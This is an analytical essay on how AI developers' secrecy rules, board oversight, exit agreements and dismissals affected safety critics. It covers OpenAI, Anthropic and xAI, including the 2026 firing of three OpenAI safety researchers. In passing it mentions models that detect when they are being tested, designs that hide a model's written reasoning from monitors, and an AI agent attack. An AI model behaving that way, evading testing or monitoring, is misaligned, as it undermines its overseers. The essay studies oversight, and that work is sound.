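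Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, responded to Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's removal, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the decision.

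The review only partly answers Toner, because WilmerHale explained why the directors acted, while she described what they had been unable to find out. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told it about safety procedures without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which does not address whether the board knew about ChatGPT's release or whether Altman described the safety processes accurately. The new directors oversaw the review and restored Altman's seat on the board the day they announced its results.

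Nobody has claimed that OpenAI kept these facts from directors for fear of a leak. Directors seem to have been better informed about security. OpenAI told its board about the 2023 intrusion, and Leopold Aschenbrenner sent some directors a memo about Chinese espionage. Other employees also told the board they were worried about weak security, according to The Indian Express, although some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The record of 2022 and 2023 is therefore weak evidence that need-to-know rules keep a board uninformed, and much better evidence that executives may fail to tell a board what it needs to know even when nothing prevents them.

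Secrecy could still make this problem worse. The employee in the hallway had to know about the test in India and know that it lacked approval. The directors' evidence against Altman included a 52-page memo from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, with many screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever and Murati had unusually wide access to information. In a strictly compartmentalized company, fewer people could connect such facts, and those who could would be easier to identify.

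These informal routes can increase the share of serious warnings that reach the board. As a hypothetical example, suppose warnings must go through four layers of management, and each layer passes on 80% of the serious ones it receives. Only about 41% will reach the board, even if nobody is dishonest. If employees also have a direct channel that independently delivers half of all serious warnings, about 70% will reach the board.

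### What a director may demand to see

Directors can seek information themselves instead of waiting for management to provide it. Anthropic and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law lets a director examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order access, and the company then has to prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders have a weaker right and must first justify their request.

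Delaware's courts have interpreted the directors' right broadly. For example, a company generally can't withhold its lawyers' advice from a director unless the board has openly set up a separate committee to receive that advice or the director has clearly become the company's adversary. "You don't need to know" is therefore a poor legal answer to a director who asks how a new model's architecture affects monitoring. Directors have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets, and the court can set conditions to protect a secret, such as limits on copying. The law therefore already gives directors more or less controlled access.

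The right covers only existing records, so a director can't use it to make the company run a new test or to question employees. A director may also lack the expertise to understand the records. The most serious limit is that the director has to know there is something to ask about. Toner could demand proof of the three approvals because Altman had mentioned them, but she could hardly have asked for records of the test in India before she knew about it.

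Delaware law partly addresses this by requiring boards to create a system for receiving bad news. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such findings. The state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business.

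The comparison with AI is fairly close, since a company that trains potentially dangerous models has at least as much reason to monitor their safety as an ice-cream maker has to monitor its factories. But a board probably meets the duty to monitor if it sets up a committee and receives regular reports, even if those reports are too optimistic. Courts usually consider such cases only after the harm has occurred.

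### What the safety committee and the trust can do

OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review management's decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California also let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

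The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the company's. He therefore lacked a company director's rights, but the agreement with California allowed him to attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. Withholding that information protects confidential discussions, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a committee that has never needed its powers from one that is reluctant to use them.

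Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of people with no financial stake in the company. Its main power is to choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed it to choose a majority eventually. It has no general power to block a model, but both the trust and the board must approve the risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that its own systems add little to the risk that other developers already create.

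The trustees are not directors, so Delaware law does not give them a director's right to see records, and they depend on what Anthropic has promised. The company sends them each approved risk report with the staff's internal feedback, so the trustees should learn about objections that the chief executive rejected. Since April 2026, the policy has also required regular briefings, and the trust can ask for an outside review and has to approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. If Anthropic doesn't want to share some information, the trustees' best option is probably to ask a director they have chosen. That director has a legal right to examine it, but the law may limit what the director can pass on.

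One reason to doubt that the trust will be a meaningful check is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. A contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 forum discussion, gave a weaker reason. The contributor argued that the trust would not provide a meaningful check in practice because the board of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic could already put the public interest ahead of shareholders' profits and win in court. The legal point may be correct, but permission to act against shareholders' interests is of little use if the shareholders choose all the directors.

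Both bodies still receive much of their information from the managers they oversee. OpenAI's committee has begun to get some from elsewhere, since Transluce will send it unredacted findings about an internal model. Anthropic's trustees get the staff's criticisms along with the report, but usually only after the chief executive has approved the report. If a criticism convinces them, they have to persuade the company to reverse a decision, which is harder than influencing one it has not yet made. Anthropic has said it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

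## Exit agreements, dismissals and resignations before October 2026

A company with secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them. Some of those people will also have criticized the company, and they may say the leak was an excuse for dismissing them. Critics of need-to-know rules suspect that AI developers use confidentiality to remove dissenters and keep former staff quiet. The developers can answer that an unpopular opinion about safety doesn't entitle anyone to break the rules.

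Both sides can be right about the same dismissal, because a manager may punish a real breach more severely when a critic commits it. The dismissal can also weaken oversight more widely, since colleagues who believe that a critic lost his job over a trivial leak may keep their own concerns to themselves, even if they are wrong about the reason.

### Telling enforcement from pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for dismissal that hides the real one. Outsiders can't observe a manager's motives, but the answers to five questions can help them judge how likely it is that a stated reason is a pretext.

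| Question | Suggests enforcement | Suggests pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company specify the breach? | It names the information and the recipient | It refers vaguely to leaking, or keeps changing its reason |
| Was the rule clear? | A written rule covered the conduct | Colleagues did the same thing with managers' knowledge |
| Did the company treat others alike? | People who never criticized it received the same penalty | Only critics did |
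| How close was the dismissal to the criticism? | The company acted soon after finding the breach | It acted soon after the criticism, on a breach it had long known about |
| Did anyone independent review it? | An outsider saw the evidence and heard both sides | The managers under criticism decided alone |

How the company treated other employees who broke the same rule is often the most informative evidence. If 20 employees broke it and the company picked one at random to dismiss, it would have only a 5% chance of picking the sole critic among them. But this comparison assumes that the company knew about the other 19. If it searched only the critic's files, it could truthfully say that it had punished every breach it found, so it helps to know what prompted the search.

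A dismissal soon after an employee raises a concern is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. If an employee raises a concern every two weeks, a dismissal for any reason will come within two weeks of the latest one. A company also has a fair excuse for being vague in public, since describing a leaked secret may spread it further. It has much less excuse for being vague with the employee, who supposedly knows the secret already, or with a reviewer who has agreed to keep it.

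### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

OpenAI dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The Information broke the story, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. It was unclear what either man was accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Most of the public detail comes from him, and he gave his side in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Zvi reminded readers that they couldn't know what Aschenbrenner's story left out.

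Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him as saying that the board then "hassled leadership about security", and reports his account that the leadership was unhappy with him and that human resources gave him an official warning. According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he also claimed the company had told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was "racist" and "unconstructive".

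The alleged leak was a different document, written in 2023, in which Aschenbrenner set out some ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). "I shared that with three external researchers for feedback. That's the leak," he told Patel, as quoted by NDTV. He said he had checked the document for sensitive information first, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI at the time. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

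He also said the company told him that the security memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work. It told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, which contradicts his account. It also said that it had dealt with the security incident, and told the board about it, before he joined the company. That is hard to reconcile with his account, which places the incident after he wrote a memo as an employee. The two sides may have meant different incidents, or one may have the order wrong.

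Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did tell him which document and which line in it were the breach. It is less clear whether the line was secret. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it wanted to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, so an outsider could already have guessed that it was planning for very capable AI by about 2027. But an insider's confirmation of the date that people in the company are planning around is stronger evidence than a guess based on a public goal. A competitor might have learned something from the line, though probably not much.

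His claim that colleagues shared documents in the same way could settle whether the leak explains his dismissal, and OpenAI could check it against its own records. The leak would be a poor explanation if dozens of researchers had sent similar notes to outside experts without even a warning, and a much better one if only he had. He said OpenAI went through his digital files after the memo. If the company found the document through that search, colleagues who had done the same thing without annoying anyone would have gone unnoticed.

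The timing is weak evidence of why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, because several months passed between the warning and the dismissal, and nobody has said publicly when OpenAI found out about the shared document. His claim about what the company told him would be far stronger evidence, but he is the only source for it. OpenAI has published no independent review of the decision.

He also said that a company lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress and government involvement, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and his actions while the board was trying to remove Sam Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Someone investigating a leak might reasonably ask about loyalty, since resentment is a common motive for leaking, but questions about whether the government should be involved in AGI have much less to do with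 who received a document.

The warning may matter more for oversight than the dismissal. Directors are responsible for the company's security and have a legal right to see its records, so no need-to-know rule could justify keeping a security memo from them. If OpenAI warned him for sending it, the company punished an employee for informing its own board. The case is less serious if the warning was for how he wrote about China, as some of what he said suggests. Only the text of the warning could show whether OpenAI had one of these reasons or both.

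Aschenbrenner himself wanted AI companies to guard their secrets more closely, as he argued in *Situational Awareness* two months after losing his job. A company that followed his advice would be stricter about notes sent to outside researchers than OpenAI was in 2023. This doesn't make his dismissal fair, since people can only obey the rules that exist at the time. But his case, the best known, doesn't fit the usual picture of a security department pursuing an advocate of openness, because by his account he was in trouble with management for saying that the company's security was bad.

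The public can learn little about Izmailov's dismissal because neither he nor OpenAI has explained it. He worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The two dismissals of people with ties to safety work may not reflect a pattern, since OpenAI could have dismissed other people for leaking without anyone reporting it.

### What departing staff at OpenAI had to sign

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best evidence that an AI developer has used legal restrictions to limit criticism. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement containing a non-disclosure clause, which forbids revealing secrets, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticizing the company, even using only public facts.

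OpenAI's non-disparagement clause applied for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation, according to Piper's report as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A former safety researcher might read in a newspaper that OpenAI had given its testers only a few days, and post online that this was reckless. She would have broken the clause without revealing anything confidential. If a former employee never criticized OpenAI, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether he approved of the company or had promised to keep quiet.

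Most of the pressure to sign came from vested equity, the stake in a company that employees have already earned by working there for an agreed time. Employees who refused to sign could lose all of it, and it was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the Vox report that Nordot summarized. In two cases that Vox examined, the departing employee had only seven days to decide. OpenAI's documents also let the company stop former employees from selling their equity. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so former employees who couldn't take part in the sales it organized might have no way to turn their equity into cash.

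Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. He told the New York Times that he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. Even if he had thought OpenAI had only a 5% chance of carrying out the threat, his expected loss from refusing would have been $85,000.

The day after Vox's first article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures show that senior executives formally approved the terms, though Altman may have signed them without reading them closely. In a message to staff that Vox obtained, Jason Kwon, the chief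 strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019.

OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds. The company would never have to carry out its threat if everyone who might criticize it signed and stayed silent.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from the ones they had signed, except where the clauses also bound the company. These changes withdrew the terms that did the most harm. But Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a promise not to enforce a contract does not change the law that let OpenAI propose it, so another developer could write something similar. They add that fear of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would eventually lose.

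The agreements could also affect people who later evaluated OpenAI from outside. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the weeks after the story broke, estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released by then. The post's incomplete list included people with senior jobs at the US and UK government AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research. An evaluator who is barred from criticizing a company can hardly report its failures honestly. However, the post doesn't establish that any particular person signed or withheld criticism, and many people may have kept quiet about their release because they had nothing they wanted to say.

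In July 2024, the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects people who report violations of securities law. A letter to its chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers referred to a formal complaint against OpenAI and asked the agency to enforce its rules, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, partly by requiring them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips.

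These allegations are more serious than those about public criticism, because a regulator can receive a secret without publishing it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the contracts illegal. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. In August, Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling such disclosures. Neither the complaint nor Grassley's letter establishes that OpenAI broke the law, and the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential.

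The exit agreements are good evidence that OpenAI restricted dissent, but poor evidence that it misused security rules to do so. A promise never to criticize the company protects its reputation, not secrets such as a model's design, which a confidentiality promise would cover. OpenAI could drop the ban on criticism without making any secret easier to steal, and it eventually did. A few weeks after the story broke, the "Right to Warn" letter asked every AI company to give up agreements that forbid criticism.

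### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, on milder terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in the summer of 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Former employees could raise safety concerns without fear that Anthropic would enforce the old clauses.

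Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, he said. At OpenAI, an employee who refused to sign could lose equity she had already earned. A severance agreement normally offers a departing employee extra money in return for promises, so someone who refuses gives up only that extra money. But severance can still buy silence, because a person who has just lost a job may find it hard to turn down several months' pay.

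McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where McCandlish posted the statement, called this a lie and said he was very confident that at least one employee's agreement had clearly forbidden any mention of the clause. In reply, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, but said that everyone could now talk about having signed one. He added that Anthropic would still honour its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements not to criticize each other. The correction gave former staff the permission they needed, but calling the agreements "unclear" made Anthropic's past practice sound better than it seems to have been.

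### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

An employer can retaliate against a worker without a secrecy rule. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in April 2024, alleges that a manager dismissed him for warning about the company's chatbot, Grok. He sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. The following account comes from the complaint filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), and no court has tested it.

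Kim says that he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI was giving too little attention and money to safety. He warned that Grok could give people usable advice on making bombs or biological weapons, and proposed testing it more strongly and training it to refuse such requests. In the summer of 2025, he also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, concluded that it did, and sent a report to the legal department in August.

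Kim's manager, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway. On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on the project and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim telephoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who said there was no basis for the decision. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba about it and that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason.

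If the complaint is accurate, the signs of pretext are strong. The stated reasons shifted, the dismissal came one working day after Kim briefed Musk, and the manager he had criticized made the decision over the safety adviser's objection. The timing is stronger evidence than it would be for most persistent critics, because the dismissal also prevented a particular presentation. However, Kim had been complaining for nine months, and well into that period, in July, he moved to the safety team full-time. Ba may simply have thought the project was going badly. The complaint describes Musk as wanting proper safety tests, so Kim's allegation is mainly about one powerful manager, not a company-wide policy against dissent.

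Hendrycks would be an important witness, but he is not disinterested. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Kim now leads the nonprofit.

Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented on the suit when Financial Express reported on it in June 2026. The case has apparently produced no ruling or settlement, and if xAI has formally answered the suit, its answer has attracted little notice. Ba left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*, which covers a different case, explains that the company has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence.

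Kim does not say that xAI accused him of leaking anything. He had the access he needed to find the problem, and he reported it to the head of the legal department and to Musk. If his account is true, he needed protection from his manager rather than more access, and need-to-know rules had little to do with the outcome.

### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment. Nobody has reported that Coxon disclosed confidential information.

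Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, Fortune (2026) reported. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Anthropic isn't known to have punished either of them.

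This is good evidence that staff at one leading developer can criticize AI development as a whole, and even their employer's preparations, without losing their jobs. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan arguably reveals as much about Anthropic as the line on AGI in Aschenbrenner's document revealed about OpenAI. The evidence is weaker on what would happen to someone who disclosed a particular test result. Anthropic's leaders have themselves said that AI could be catastrophic, so agreeing with that in public is less risky than contradicting a company claim about one of its models.

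Coxon's warning was also general. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that models detect when people are testing them, a finding researchers had already published. Readers can do little to check such a general warning. A specific warning, such as that a company had skipped a particular test on a particular date, is more useful because a regulator could check it. Need-to-know rules restrict these specific warnings, and a former employee who gives one takes a much greater legal risk.

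Money can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Someone who stays for years may own a large stake in her employer, which could lose value if people took her warning seriously. OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements didn't remove that reason to keep quiet, and no change to the secrecy rules would.

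## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang are better documented than Aschenbrenner's, because all three have given their accounts and OpenAI has replied to parts of them. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the three researchers call this a pretext. The company has not said publicly what the information was.

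Korbak studied how well people can monitor models' written reasoning and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Before joining the company, all three worked on the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

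The three researchers were also outspoken. The commentator Zvi quotes posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing.

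### From a design debate to a leak investigation

In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal urging developers not to make this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning.

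Balesni told the Wall Street Journal, in the story Hindustan Times carried, that he had discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

If so, the main question is how far the authorization went. Permission to discuss a proposal may not cover every version of the text or every way of sending it. It is also hard to propose avoiding a design without describing it, and Balesni had to judge which details were secret. But Greenblatt had already written about the general idea, so the most valuable thing he could have learned from an OpenAI employee was probably whether the company was working on such a design.

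Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt because both were involved in METR's limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information published its story about the technique behind OpenAI's new model, Astra. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators told the three that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. The Wall Street Journal first reported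 the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Greenblatt denies being the source and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and say they don't know who was. They add that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. This is plausible, but someone alarmed by a new design might have wanted the public to know about it.

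In its published statements, OpenAI doesn't accuse any of the three of leaking to The Information. The leak prompted the investigation, but the company may have dismissed them for something else it found while investigating.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley, and they protect secrets if somebody steals a phone. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a particular researcher leaked. If all leakers and half of innocent researchers use disappearing messages, learning that this researcher uses them should raise that chance only to about 18%.

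Deleted messages can still be a problem in themselves, because the company can't check what its staff told an outsider. The messages might also have cleared the people who sent them. A company under investigation has another reason to object, because it must preserve relevant records. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But METR had published its report by then, and OpenAI has not publicly given record preservation as a reason.

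### Three accounts and OpenAI's replies

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still developing | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He had authorization and removed sensitive details | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
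| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access, and opened a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He received "no details on what I said or did or when" and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

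Korbak later gave the Journal a slightly fuller account, saying OpenAI had told him he used "unsanctioned channels" to interact with a third party. He and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. So OpenAI seems to have told Korbak what was wrong with how he communicated, but not which secret, if any, he had given away. Using the wrong app to say permitted things is a much less serious violation than revealing a model's design.

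Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He publicly invited the company to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported his work with other companies.

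Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email and has little to do with outside evaluators. She says the executive gave her access to an email account for recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. OpenAI's IT staff did not remove it, and she couldn't do so herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking whose they were. In September she opened one of the executive's sensitive messages by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and shared the contents with nobody.

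If her account is right, OpenAI broke the rule of least privilege by leaving her with access she no longer needed and didn't want. The company's reply is puzzling. If the access was not a problem, the company must object to something else, such as how often she opened the executive's messages or what she did with them, but it has not said which. In a combined inbox, "repeatedly" could describe deliberate snooping or a series of ordinary clicks. The email system's records could probably show which it was, and her requests to IT should have dates.

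The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". The three say that nobody at the company ever raised the allegation with them and that they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the memo played any part in its decision.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

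### Enforcement or pretext

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI was enforcing its rules or using them as a pretext. OpenAI has named a type of misconduct, but not the information involved, the recipient or the date. Its explanation hasn't clearly changed, since its first statement referred to "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which could cover Wang's case as well as the other two. But Korbak says the only reason he heard at his dismissal concerned METR, while Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Both accounts could be true if whoever spoke to Korbak mentioned only part of the case against him.

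OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, including the privacy of the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit. These reasons are weaker for not telling the three themselves, though OpenAI's lawyers might fear that a written explanation would help the researchers sue. Zvi points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether it ever told the researchers about the additional breach.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information are clear, while the letter describes the Hugging Face inquiry as unprecedented, with policies "being developed in real time". A company can clearly ban sharing secrets without having a clear rule about which app to use with an auditor. Korbak's use of Signal is harder to defend because he could already reach Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack. His case would be stronger if his managers knew about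 the chats or used Signal with outsiders themselves, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

Little is known about how OpenAI treated other employees. Its investigators questioned more people than these three, so the company should know whether anyone else had similar chats and kept their job. Hundreds of employees signed the pacing petition and there were no reports of mass dismissals, which suggests that signing it was not enough to get someone dismissed. However, the three were much more prominent in the safety debate than a typical signatory.

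The fact that all three were critics is weak evidence that OpenAI was looking for critics, because the investigators started with people who might have talked to Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher. To use invented percentages, if critics made up 10% of the staff but 80% of that group, the chance that three people chosen at random would all be critics is 0.1% for the whole staff and about 51% for the group. However, a search that starts with outside safety contacts will mostly find breaches by people who work on safety.

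The timing doesn't reveal much about why OpenAI dismissed the researchers either. OpenAI acted a week after it examined the phones, which is consistent with enforcing its rules. It also acted about a month after METR's report embarrassed it. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR's inquiry. Managers could plausibly have resented the employee who dealt with METR. But the three had been raising concerns for months, so a dismissal at almost any time would have come soon after they raised one.

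There is no sign that anyone independent has reviewed the decision. OpenAI investigated the matter itself and has not mentioned an outside reviewer in its statements. The recipients of the three researchers' letter included the Safety and Security Committee, which can require reports from management. The committee has not said publicly that it asked for the evidence.

The answers give more reason to distrust the process than to accept either side's account of the motive. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could settle much of the dispute, probably within days, by reading the authorization Balesni received, the version of the proposal he shared, the policies in force that summer and the records of Wang's inbox. The deleted messages may be unrecoverable, and even a complete record might not show whether the managers would have forgiven the same conduct in people they found less troublesome.

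### Congress, California and the missing answers

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

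These are the right questions, because the answers would identify the alleged breach and allow comparison with other cases. The lawmakers asked for a reply by 13 November. If OpenAI sent one, neither side seems to have published it.

The letter also gives a reason not to rely entirely on OpenAI's own account. Citing The New York Times, it says two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

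The term "whistleblower" does not fit the three researchers' own accounts well, because it usually means someone who reports wrongdoing that their employer wants kept quiet. The three say they shared no confidential information outside OpenAI and that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Their defence is therefore that they did authorized work, which does not settle whether the law protects such contacts.

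Casar's group had no power to compel an answer. But Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). If a committee chose to pursue the matter, it could then demand OpenAI's policies and the file on the company's investigation, though it might have to protect any genuine secrets in the documents.

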